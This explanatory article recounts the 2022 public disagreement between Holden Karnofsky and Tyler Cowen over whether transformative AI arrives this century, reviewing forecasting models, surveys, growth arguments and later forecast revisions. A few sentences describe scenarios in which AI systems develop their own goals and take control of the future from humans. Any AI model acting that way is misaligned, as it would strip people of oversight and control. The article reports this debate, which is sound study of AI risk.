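# Holden Karnofsky and Tyler Cowen on transformative AI and the most important century

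## Who said what, and where: the record of the 2022 exchange

In February and March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen and Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, disagreed in public about whether artificial intelligence is likely to transform the world before 2100. Karnofsky could not see how anyone arrived at a probability much below one in three. Cowen refused to take any such technology for granted and thought nuclear war was by far the larger danger. The written record consists of two posts on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, the second of them almost entirely an e-mail from Karnofsky, and a later post in which Karnofsky answered a third person's criticisms of that e-mail.

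The dispute is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky defines it more loosely as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", and focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. His interest in the subject grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Many effective altruists also accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority today. For a longtermist, a technology that might settle the long-run future within a few decades matters a great deal, even if its arrival is far from certain.

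### The two men

Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University in Virginia and founded Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok. He also hosts Conversations with Tyler, an interview podcast produced by the university's Mercatus Center. It had reached episode 297 by early December 2026. Cowen doubted AI forecasts but was interested in technology. In the show's review of the year, Conversations with Tyler (2022), he described his work at the time as speeding up scientific progress and reforming the two main American agencies that fund research.

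Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar and became known for recommending those that provide malaria nets and deworming pills. Through that work he met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and the three started Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) to give away the couple's fortune. He was its co-chief executive at the time of the exchange. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, report that he sat on the board of OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in January 2025. He works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models.

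Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, as the headline of that article indicates. She co-founded the company, owns equity in it and, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), chairs its board. Karnofsky discloses the conflict of interest and has written that he intends to be highly transparent about it. He adds that the world would pause AI development if the decision were his, and that nearly everything he advocates would lower the value of the equity if it had any effect. The family tie is older than his job. He once shared a home with Daniela's brother Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and the siblings left OpenAI in late 2020 to found the company. The interest therefore also bears on what he wrote in 2022, although the e-mail relies mainly on published forecasts that readers can check for themselves.

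### What Karnofsky had already argued

The e-mail to Cowen condensed an argument Karnofsky had made in "The Most Important Century", a 2021 series on his blog, Cold Takes. The thesis is that this century may decide humanity's long-run future, chiefly because of AI. Karnofsky told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that year that he wrote the series because Open Philanthropy was committing large amounts of money and talent on the strength of this belief, while the reasoning was scattered across informal documents and conversations that sceptics could not examine. The foundation's staff had turned parts of it into technical reports, and the series was meant to connect them for a lay reader.

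The argument starts from economic growth. For most of human history the world economy grew by less than 0.1% a year, and since about 1800 it has grown by more than 2% a year. Karnofsky explains the acceleration as a loop, most plainly in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. People have ideas, the ideas raise productivity and produce more resources, and the resources support more people, who have more ideas. An economy with such a loop grows faster and faster. The loop broke a couple of centuries ago, when people who became richer stopped having more children, so extra resources no longer led to more people with ideas.

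AI could restore that link. If software could do everything that people do to advance science and technology, extra resources would again lead to extra researchers, in the form of more computers running more copies of the software. Karnofsky thinks such software is possible because brains already do this work, and they are small, numerous and made of cheap materials. The result would be explosive growth. He told 80,000 Hours that advances one might vaguely expect to take 100,000 years could take ten years or even one. He offered these loose figures to illustrate how much an accelerating process can shorten a timetable.

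Of the technologies that might follow, Karnofsky gives the most attention to digital people, which are computer simulations of people so exact that they would respond to any event as the original would. He illustrates the idea with a video game in which the football player Jerry Rice looks a little more lifelike in each year's edition. A digital person would be the end point of those improvements. He thinks digital people would probably matter morally because he sees no strong reason why consciousness could run on neurons but not on chips, though he grants that everyone is confused about consciousness. The thesis does not depend on digital people, and in the conversation with Patel he calls them one example of how unfamiliar the future could become.

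The last step makes the century *important* rather than merely eventful. A civilisation close to the limits of possible technology could spread across the galaxy and control its surroundings well enough to remain stable for extremely long periods. Its initial values and distribution of power might then become locked in, with no later generation able to revise them. Karnofsky stresses that the outcome could be good or bad. Carelessly designed AI systems might develop their own goals and run the world in place of humans, or ill-meaning governments might gain control of the technology. A careful transition, however, might end much of material scarcity. The people alive when the explosion begins would have the last chance to influence the outcome.

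Karnofsky expects readers to find all this too strange to believe, and says that its strangeness was his own main objection in 2014. He replies that we already live at an extraordinary moment, whether or not growth slows down. Growth at today's rate could hardly last another 8,200 years, because 2% a year would multiply the economy by about 3 × 10⁷⁰ in that time, or very roughly one present-day world economy for every atom in the galaxy. If growth slows down instead, we are living in the few centuries of fastest growth there will ever be.

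That reply removes a reason for dismissing the thesis out of hand, but an extraordinary era could last for thousands of years, and the arithmetic doesn't show that transformative AI will arrive before 2100. Karnofsky agrees; he told Patel that these passages only answer a point of scepticism and that the central claim concerns AI. The thesis therefore depends heavily on a forecast. He put the chance that AI will automate the key tasks of science and technology this century at more than one half. He also considered whether a 0.1% chance would be enough to justify much of the foundation's work, given the stakes, and said he was not really sure that it would. A critic who could show that the probability is low enough would, by Karnofsky's own account, put much of the practical case in doubt.

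### The lunch, the posts and the e-mail

Cowen's first contribution was the Marginal Revolution post *Are nuclear weapons or Rogue AI the more dangerous risk?* He wrote that he had planned a long post on that question because a leader of the effective altruism movement had urged him to write it "during a Sichuan lunch". Then, on 27 February 2022, three days after invading Ukraine, Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert, and Cowen decided that a short post might be more effective. He argued that nuclear weapons exist and work, whereas the case for dangerous AI depends on technical progress that history does not justify assuming. He linked to a long essay on AI by the blogger Scott Alexander and said the topic was so complicated it made his head hurt.

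Cowen published Karnofsky's answer on 9 March 2022 in the Marginal Revolution post *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. After an ellipsis, the e-mail opens with an analogy to climate science. Karnofsky observed that debates among specialists there are complex enough to confuse a newcomer, but that climatologists' broad conclusions are still worth considering where they differ from conventional wisdom. He then listed forecasting models, expert surveys, prediction platforms and growth trends that in his view all pointed to transformative AI this century, and asked Cowen to say more if he put the probability far below one in three.

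Karnofsky also reckoned that a one-in-three probability would put transformative AI within a factor of two of the chance of a nuclear war this century, and he thought a typical nuclear war was at least ten times less likely to have effects lasting into the very long run. He was weighing the two by their consequences for the distant future, a standard that longtermists accept and that Cowen does not mention in his post. Cowen had instead judged which danger was greater largely from what is already known to work.

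Cowen did not rebut the e-mail. He linked to the series with the exclamation "That is our century, people!", described the post as a follow-up to their in-person dialogue, and gave Karnofsky "the last word (for now)". Because Cowen wrote so little in this exchange, a fair account of why he doubted the forecasts has to draw on his other writing and remarks.

Two links in this sequence are likely inferences. Cowen never named his lunch companion. Karnofsky fits the description, since he was a leader of the movement and had by then debated the matter with Cowen face to face, but so might others, and the lunch and the dialogue may have been separate occasions. Cowen also wrote that the discussion with Karnofsky "started with this post of mine" without giving the post's title in his text. The February post is much the best candidate. The e-mail returns to its comparison with nuclear war, and it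 offers itself as a better starting point than "an exchange between Eliezer, Ajeya, me and Scott", which reads like a response to Cowen's complaint about the Scott Alexander essay. (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra are AI researchers whose disagreement over forecasting methods Alexander had written about.)

The most detailed criticism came from Matthew Barnett, who wrote some of the AI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus and responded on Twitter the same day. He had already examined one of Karnofsky's main sources that February in Barnett (2022), *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Barnett said that he broadly agreed with the e-mail but found several of its statements misleading, above all the suggestion that models, surveys and Metaculus were in agreement. Karnofsky replied point by point in Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, probably on 31 March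 2022, judging by a date-like number in a link to the passage. He conceded that he had worded one claim badly, stood by nearly all the rest, and blamed most of the problems on the brevity of the e-mail, which he had deliberately simplified.

Barnett answered again in the comments beneath his February critique. He objected to being cast as an opponent and narrowed his outright disagreements to two claims, which he called non-central. One was that hardly any specific arguments exist for a date after 2100, and the other was that the economist Robin Hanson also expects a kind of transformative AI this century. Barnett examined the e-mail more closely than anyone else in the exchange, and he accepted its general direction. Nobody examined it as closely from Cowen's position.

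### The podcast and the interviews

No part of the exchange took place on *Conversations with Tyler*, and Karnofsky was not a guest on the show in 2022. In the year-end review, producer Jeff Holmes put the number of releases that year at 28, including the review itself. The Mercatus Center's episode list names all 28, with 18 on one page (12 January to 24 August) and ten on another (1 September to 28 December). Together the two pages cover 15 December 2021 to 19 April 2023, and Karnofsky appears on neither. For most other episodes, the show's index gives a tagline but no guest's name, so it cannot rule out an appearance in another year.

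The podcast did cover related subjects in the same months. Cowen's interview with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was then one of effective altruism's largest donors, came out on 9 March, the day of Karnofsky's e-mail. An interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, followed on 10 August. After Bankman-Fried's company FTX collapsed that November, Cowen told Holmes that he thought the leadership at Open Philanthropy "excellent", which suggests that he disputed Karnofsky's forecast without objecting to his work.

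Karnofsky explained the thesis at length only to other interviewers. His 2021 conversation with 80,000 Hours covers every part of the series. He also discussed it that year with the journalist Ezra Klein. In the transcript, The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein admits to "a lot of trouble believing" the wilder predictions but thinks it useful to entertain them. Karnofsky's conversation with Patel, which lasts almost two hours, gives the clearest account of the growth argument and of how he changed his mind after 2014. Metacast's *Holden Karnofsky* (2023) dates that conversation to 3 January 2023, ten months after the e-mail.

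Karnofsky gave two long interviews while at Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he argues that a leading AI company can reduce risk from the inside, for example by developing safety measures cheap enough for competitors to adopt. Clearer Thinking's *The most important century*, released on 28 August 2025, is closer to the dispute with Cowen because the host, Spencer Greenberg, raises the questions of whether science has already made its easiest discoveries and whether large numbers of AI systems could significantly speed up research.

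## Karnofsky's case: forecasting models, surveys and growth trends

Karnofsky's e-mail lists five kinds of evidence in about five lines and gives almost no numbers. Most of the numbers are in *AI Timelines*, a post from his 2021 series that brings together a survey of AI researchers and several technical reports. Many of the reports are by Open Philanthropy, and Karnofsky discloses his connection to it. Outside specialists reviewed most of the reports, and some disagreed with them on significant points. The evidence varies a good deal in strength, but readers can't tell that from the e-mail alone.

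### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, started from the human brain, which performs roughly 10¹⁵ elementary calculations a second, and allowed for AI being somewhat less efficient. Training a neural network of that size takes far more computation than running it, and the amount depends on how long the system must work at a task before it can learn whether it succeeded. Cotra estimated that the whole training run would take about 10³⁰ calculations if the system must work for minutes, and about 10³⁶ if it must work for years. Her other reference points ranged from 10²⁴, the number of calculations one brain does between birth and adulthood, to 10⁴¹, the number all animal nervous systems did during evolution.

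In 2020 a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ calculations, so a training run of 10³³ calculations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. But chips were getting cheaper, better algorithms needed less computation for the same result, and AI companies were spending more. Cotra projected these trends forward, estimated when somebody could afford the computation each anchor called for, and weighted the anchors by plausibility. Karnofsky summarizes the result as a chance of transformative AI of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

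Karnofsky used the biological anchors method to set bounds on when transformative AI might arrive. He didn't think anyone would actually build it through one enormous run of trial and error. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) also acknowledges that computing power is probably not the only obstacle, since good training data and environments may be harder to get. On Cotra's projections, developers could by 2060 afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and by 2100 they could match the computing of all animals in history. Anyone who expects no transformative AI by then has to explain what would still be missing after decades of abundant computing.

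Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the whole approach mistaken. The e-mail mentions only that he expects AI sooner, which is true but leaves out why he objected. He doubted that the architecture behind the calculation could reach human-level intelligence, and if it couldn't, its computing needs would set no bound. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky replies that something not too far from that architecture probably could, so the estimate works as a "soft upper bound". Measuring brains cannot settle that disagreement. Yudkowsky agreed that AI would probably come this century, but he did not support this way of showing it.

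Barnett objected to the projections in Cotra's report, which assume that hardware efficiency doubles every 2.5 years. He pointed out that the recent figure was nearer 3.5 years. Over 80 years that means 23 doublings instead of 32, a more than 500-fold difference in efficiency. Karnofsky replied in Cold Takes that the report includes a conservative version with a 3.5-year doubling time and a ceiling on efficiency 10,000 times above the current level. Hardware would reach that ceiling after about 47 years, yet the weighted average still gives a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100, and only the evolution anchor gives a lower figure.

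Karnofsky conceded that he had worded this point poorly. He had told Cowen that the many ways of running the analysis "all point to transformative AI this century", which sounds as if no plausible version could reach a different conclusion. He had meant only that Cotra tried many approaches, and he wrote "that's my bad". The concession barely weakens his case, because even the conservative version puts the probability well above one in three. But the versions share one framework, so they would all fail if Yudkowsky's criticism of it were right.

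### Surveys and Metaculus

The survey was a 2016 poll of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents' answers imply that the chance of human-level machine intelligence is about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. Barnett replied that the median date for full automation of labour was 2138. Karnofsky answered that only some respondents had been asked that question and that he was citing the main forecast. He had mentioned the later dates in his series, though not to Cowen.

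Both had their figures right, and the gap between them is the survey's most informative result. Full automation of labour is not obviously a much harder goal than human-level machine intelligence. If a change of wording can move the median by almost 80 years, the respondents probably had no settled view. Karnofsky saw signs that AI researchers were not thinking very hard about the question, and he compared relying on them to asking solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. The survey does support his more modest claim that his forecast did not contradict any expert consensus.

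Karnofsky cited Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from members of the public, without naming a question. Barnett said the site had no consensus on transformative AI, and that the median answer to his own question was later than 2100. Karnofsky had meant two other questions, about when the first artificial general intelligence will exist and be publicly known. Barnett's question was about AI's effects on economic growth figures. Karnofsky thought growth was a poor test because official figures might leave out a digital economy, badly designed AI might derail civilisation, or people might slow growth to allow time for safety work. He added that the median on Barnett's question was volatile and was just below 2100 when he wrote.

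Those exceptions are possible, but explosive growth is central to Karnofsky's argument. Forecasters who expect general AI this century and a growth explosion around the end of it disagree with him about an important step in that argument. Metaculus gave much stronger support to his forecast of general AI than to his forecast of its effects.

### Economic growth

The e-mail's boldest claim is that "the most naive extrapolations" of economic growth imply a singularity, or at least a new mode of growth, this century. Over most of history, the growth rate rose as the economy got larger. If it kept rising in the same way, output would grow faster than exponentially, and the formula would reach infinity on a definite date. For example, if growth starts at 2% a year and the rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, that date is 50 years away. Nobody expects infinite output, because the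 formula would stop applying by then. An Open Philanthropy projection of this general kind has explosive growth starting between 2043 and 2065, meaning growth of more than 30% a year, which would double the world economy in under three years.

Such a projection treats the past two centuries of fairly steady growth as an interruption. Karnofsky himself says growth will accelerate again only if something like AI supplies the extra researchers, so the trend isn't separate evidence that AI will arrive. A second report from the foundation concludes more cautiously that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. The evidence supports this conclusion much better than it supports a specific arrival date.

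Karnofsky's 8,200-year argument, from his interview with 80,000 Hours, is based on compound interest. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years, or about 234 times in 8,200 years, which would make it an impossible 3 × 10⁷⁰ times larger. Such growth cannot last, but it might end by slowing down, without speeding up first.

### Semi-informative priors and the floor of one in three

An Open Philanthropy report on semi-informative priors estimated a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2100, within a range of 5% to 35%. The estimate is based on how long people have been trying to build transformative AI, how many researchers and how much computing they have devoted to it, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded, but not on what AI systems can do. Every year of failure suggests that the problem is hard, but effort is growing fast, so the coming decades will contain far more attempts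 than the past ones did.

Barnett called Karnofsky's use of the report misleading because these figures are quite consistent with a date after 2100. Karnofsky had cited it only to show that his claim faces no "giant burden of proof", and he asked what was misleading about that if Barnett agreed. He was right on that narrow point. But 20% is well below one in three, so Karnofsky could not follow the reasoning of someone who relied on this method alone. His one-in-three minimum depends on evidence about AI itself.

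Raising the probability from 20% to one third does not take much of this evidence. In odds, 20% is 1 to 4 and one third is 1 to 2, so what we observe about AI need only be twice as likely in a world that will have transformative AI by 2100 as in one that won't. Going from 20% to Karnofsky's own forecast of two thirds requires a factor of eight. Someone who starts at 5% needs a factor of nine or ten to reach even one third.

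| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | more than 10% | about 50% (by 2055) | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own forecast | more than 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |
| Range he found understandable | 10% to 50% | 25% to 75% | one third to 90% |

Karnofsky set the floor by judgment rather than by formula. He asked himself how surprised he would be if transformative AI had not arrived by a given year, converted his answer into a probability, and lowered it to account for the burden of proof. "Mildly surprised" would normally mean 60% to 65% to him, but for 2060 he lowered it to 50%. He then considered how far a reasonable person's estimate might be from his own. He could sympathise with someone who said 50% by 2100, and somewhat with someone who said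 one in three. He would want to know the basis for any lower estimate.

He also told Cowen that specific arguments for a date after 2100 were close to nonexistent. Barnett had offered some, but Karnofsky replied that they were reasons for AI to take longer, other things being equal, and that nobody had built them into a forecast with a median after 2100. He said he might stand by his claim even if somebody did, unless the forecast had held up under wide discussion and seemed strong to him. That is a lot to ask of sceptics, because no field of experts studied these questions, as Karnofsky observed, and people who think a technology is remote seldom build detailed models of when it will arrive.

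Robin Hanson, a sceptic who had written a book about the future, expects "ems", human brains copied into software, to transform the economy. He thinks AI that people design from scratch will take longer. Barnett said that Hanson had recently put AI more than a century away, so Karnofsky could not count him as forecasting transformative AI this century. Karnofsky replied that he had written "of a sort" because ems are digital minds that cause an explosion of growth. He is right to count them towards the thesis that this century may be the most important. But ems would come from scanning brains, so their arrival would tell us little about whether machine learning can do the same job. Hanson's forecast supports Karnofsky's conclusion, though Hanson disputes the route that biological anchors describe.

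### The comparison with nuclear war

The comparison uses two ratios from the e-mail that Marginal Revolution published. The probabilities of AI and nuclear war differ by a factor of two, and their chances of having very long-run effects differ by a factor of ten. On the reading least favourable to AI, nuclear war has a probability of 2/3 and AI 1/3. If *q* is the chance that a nuclear war has such effects, AI contributes 1/3 × 10*q* and nuclear war 2/3 × *q*, so AI matters five times as much. The two would matter equally if AI's probability were 1/15, or about 7%, and nuclear war's stayed at 2/3.

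If the chance of transformative AI is only the 20% from semi-informative priors, AI still matters three times as much as nuclear war, so a reader can reject the one-in-three floor and keep Karnofsky's ranking. The factor of ten is harder to judge because the e-mail contains no argument for it. If the chance is one in three, that factor would have to fall to two for nuclear war to matter as much as AI.

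This sum includes good effects, such as AI ending poverty for ever, as well as bad ones, so we can't yet use it to answer Cowen's question about danger. To compare dangers, we have to multiply AI's share by the chance that its lasting effects are bad. Assuming all the lasting effects of nuclear war are bad, AI is the greater danger only if that chance is above one in five. The sum also leaves out everyone a nuclear war would kill, unless their deaths changed the distant future.

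### How the forecasts have fared

By 2026 Cotra's date looked about twenty years too late. Scott Alexander revisited her report that February in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that she had been right about much that her critics disputed. Computing power did drive progress, and her forecasts of spending and the price of computation were close. Her large error was in algorithms. She expected their efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, but it improved by about 200%. As a result, effective computing power (computation multiplied by the efficiency of its use) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. At the actual rate, a trillion-fold increase takes about 12 years, instead of about 22 at the rate she expected. When John Crox put the newer figures into a successor to her model, its estimate for general AI moved to 2030.

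Barnett and Karnofsky had thus argued over a number that mattered less than one neither of them examined closely. In his reply, Karnofsky did touch on the more important factor, software improvement, by suggesting that slow hardware would push developers toward it.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) argues that a single bad number doesn't explain the failure. Averaging several estimates helps only when each has some connection to reality, and nematode worms account for over 90% of the computing in the evolution anchor. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment Alexander highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, noticed that Cotra had judged AI's efficiency partly by comparing kidneys with dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. This is a serious problem for anyone using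 the method to predict a date. It matters less for Karnofsky's bound, which required only that enough computing be available by 2100, and the errors so far have made that bound too loose.

His upper limits have held up less well. In 2021 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo commented under the post that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought humanity to a point of no return by then. Karnofsky answered that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, had been available for over a year and nobody seemed to have got it to do much that resembled economically useful human work. His description was fair at the time but turned out to be a poor guide to the next five years.

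Yudkowsky's complaint is the opposite of Cowen's. In late 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he charged that Open Philanthropy had based its funding on a median timeline of 30 years or more and a chance of ruin below 10%, at the expense of sounder views. A researcher who had worked at an organization the foundation had funded agreed that those were roughly its beliefs in 2020. He thought they made little difference to technical grants, because funders prefer to prepare for early arrival, when their help matters most. Another commenter, who had worked on a later Open Philanthropy model with shorter timelines, said that its basic argument existed by December 2021, well before ChatGPT. These replies weaken the charge about money, though they come from people close to the foundation, but the charge that its median date was too late stands. Yudkowsky's own record is also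 mixed. He had suspected that scaling up the GPT architecture would stall not far beyond GPT-3, but according to Astral Codex Ten, the scaling laws have mostly held.

Forecasters with much shorter timelines have predicted progress both too fast and too slow. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In November 2026 the group found that it had become too cautious. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

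Their main reason was a study of Anthropic, now Karnofsky's employer, by the independent evaluator METR. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that the company's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests since October 2025, up from about 15. That is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, the forecasters put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7-fold. Even under the forecasters' most aggressive model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4%. The speed-up is fairly well supported, but the share due to AI is a guess, and the public report omits the detailed evidence on what caused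 the speed-up.

Cotra has moved in the same direction. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance to near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year, according to a summary of her Planned Obsolescence forecasts. Within about two months, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts had been much too conservative.

Some specialists still expect a longer wait. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* uses Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, as its example of someone with long timelines. His median for the full automation of remote work is 2045, which is still before mid-century and earlier than Cotra's original median. Karnofsky's floor now looks too low as a forecast of when the capability will arrive. But indexes of test scores don't measure the capability's effect on economic growth, which was the subject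 of Barnett's Metaculus question.

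## Cowen's case: the historical record and the economics of bottlenecks

In his February 2022 post, Cowen gives reasons to distrust anyone who offers a date or probability for transformative AI, then judges nuclear war to be the greater danger. He offers no date or probability himself. His reasons concern how likely the technology is, but his judgment also depends on which risks deserve attention now, and he moves from one question to the other within a few lines.

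### The February 2022 post

In the Marginal Revolution post, Cowen made two arguments from history. First, the economy did not grow for most of the human past, and sometimes it shrank, so he would not take "any particular form of technological progress for granted" on any schedule. Second, he thought past thinkers had predicted the future badly, and he warned readers not to judge them by the few who became famous for getting something big right.

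The record of zero growth proves less than it seems to, because someone in 1700 could have used it to rule out the industrial revolution. Karnofsky had already considered a better version of the objection, based only on the past two centuries. It holds that growth has stayed at a few per cent a year, and that if AI were about to change everything, it should already be speeding up the American economy. He called this a reasonable view and said it made him especially sceptical that transformative AI would arrive before 2036. He countered that growth has accelerated over the long run, and that the steady centuries might be a "blip" by comparison.

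Bad past predictions are a good reason for wide uncertainty, but they don't show which way to move an estimate. People who cannot see far ahead will miss some technologies that arrive sooner than expected and predict others that never arrive. Karnofsky relied on an Open Philanthropy review of old AI forecasts, which found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. If so, AI forecasters have had one notable period of over-optimism, which is a weaker reason to distrust them than an unbroken run of false alarms would be.

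Even if forecasters of AI's arrival face no "giant burden of proof", Karnofsky's larger thesis needs more evidence. He estimated that any given century has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation. He gave this century a 15% to 30% chance of being the most important, and acknowledged that the gap of about a hundredfold left him with a burden of proof. He tried to reduce that burden by citing other signs that the period is unusual, such as the world economy having grown more in two centuries than in all earlier history. Cowen could therefore have accepted the forecast of AI and still demanded much more evidence that its effects would be permanent.

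Cowen's case about nuclear weapons begins with undisputed facts. The weapons work, countries can use them without inventing anything further, and they are destructive whether or not anyone "aligns" them. These facts show that a catastrophe is possible, but not how often to expect one. Cowen thought the chance of nuclear use at that moment was "pretty low" and arrived at a large risk by imagining similar crises repeated over a few centuries, with more nuclear powers. An illustrative chance of 0.5% a year becomes 39% over one century and 78% over three. Yet he judged AI by what might be possible in the next few decades. The risk from AI would also rise over three centuries, and Karnofsky's numerical comparison at least used the same hundred years for both risks.

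Cowen ended the post by asking how many public intellectuals had made it their main cause to ensure that nuclear states can tell an incoming rocket from a flock of birds. He guessed zero. An extra person may well do more good on a neglected problem than on a fashionable one, even if the fashionable one is larger. This is probably the soundest part of the post, and it does not depend on transformative AI being unlikely.

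Karnofsky answered the point about attention in an e-mail that Marginal Revolution published, comparing March 2022 with early January 2020, just before COVID spread. He argued that the evidence was not conclusive but justified high alert, because by the time everyone is sure it may be too late to act. The comparison benefits from hindsight, since many outbreaks that look alarming in their first weeks fade away. It is a much better argument for modest preparation than for drastic measures.

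### Radical agnosticism

A year later Cowen no longer doubted the technology. In March 2023 he called AI "a truly major, transformational technological advance" in a post titled "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history", which The Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023). In a 2026 podcast interview, Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he described when he changed his plans. He had early access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and decided within two or three minutes that the AI revolution had arrived. He said his 2013 book *Average Is Over* had more or less predicted it, but it came perhaps five years sooner than he expected.

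He now applied his doubts about prediction to AI's consequences. Nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would bring, so he recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including human extinction. He thought arguing at length about such scenarios makes people too gloomy, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated society that holds together. He also thought standing still was not a safe option, because the calm of recent decades was ending anyway and China might lead if America waited. "We should take the plunge," he wrote, though he supported AI safety research and had funded some through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme.

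Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten, that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect safety. If a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached Earth, we could list dozens of harmless explanations, but the length of the list would not be evidence about the danger. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and complained that Cowen's phrase "a distant possibility" could mean almost any number. Alexander was right about the list, but he also wrote that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. That rule divides the possibilities equally, much like the reasoning he had just criticized in Cowen.

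The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputed the idea that catastrophe is one scenario among many. In Mowshowitz (2023), *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, he argued that systems smarter and faster than people, able to copy themselves and pursue goals, would by default take control of the future, and that most of the ways this could go are bad for us. If he is right about the default, uncertainty about the details is no reason to worry less. Cowen does not accept that default, however, and analogies with printing or fire cannot settle the disagreement, since neither could pursue a goal.

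Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, which Karnofsky read in draft, returns to the 2022 exchange. Aschenbrenner recalled that Karnofsky had said AI might come soon and that Cowen had dismissed such forecasts, and he wrote that Cowen "was wrong". He therefore distrusted the new claim that nobody could foresee the risk. He tried to argue in Cowen's own historical terms, saying that AI would be the most powerful weapon ever made and that the Cold War's near-accidents show why its owners must be able to control it reliably. Aschenbrenner overstated Cowen's earlier position a little, because Cowen had refused to count on AI's arrival but had not said it could not happen. Aschenbrenner's own estimate was about a 5% chance of catastrophe within 20 years. Someone can thus share much of Cowen's optimism and still want a large research effort on control.

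Cowen has repeatedly asked people worried about AI risk for a better case. He did so on the economist Russ Roberts's podcast EconTalk (Cowen 2023, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*), where he also objected that they were too ready to give the state more power over an uncertain danger. At the end of 2025, he said in Conversations with Tyler (2025) that peer review, market prices and most superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) were against them, so the "burden of proof is on them". He used climate science as his model, saying that refereeing had confirmed that warming is real and had shown that some claims about its costs were weaker. Karnofsky's e-mail had used climatology to defend broad conclusions that outsiders find hard to check. In effect, Cowen replies that climatologists earned trust in such conclusions through peer review, which AI forecasters have mostly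 skipped.

His appeal to markets is harder to assess. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, notes that Cowen has been challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that others could invest in. Yglesias had received mostly bullish advice from them, such as "buy Nvidia", and it paid off. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful and then dangerous has good reason to buy shares in the companies building it. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so high share prices are weak evidence of safety.

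### Why plentiful intelligence might not bring explosive growth

Cowen's economic argument is more specific than his agnosticism. He explained it most fully in a conversation with Patel, recorded at the Progress Conference in 2024 and released in January 2025. Suppose an economy has five inputs and one of them, intelligence, suddenly becomes plentiful. The other four then limit output, and each further increase in intelligence adds less. Economists call one version of this cost disease. When some industries become more productive, wages rise everywhere, so a string quartet costs more because it still needs four players. Industries with slow productivity growth therefore take a growing share of spending. Cowen roughly estimated that government, health care, education and non-profits make up half of the American economy, and he thought AI might take 30 years to transform or replace them.

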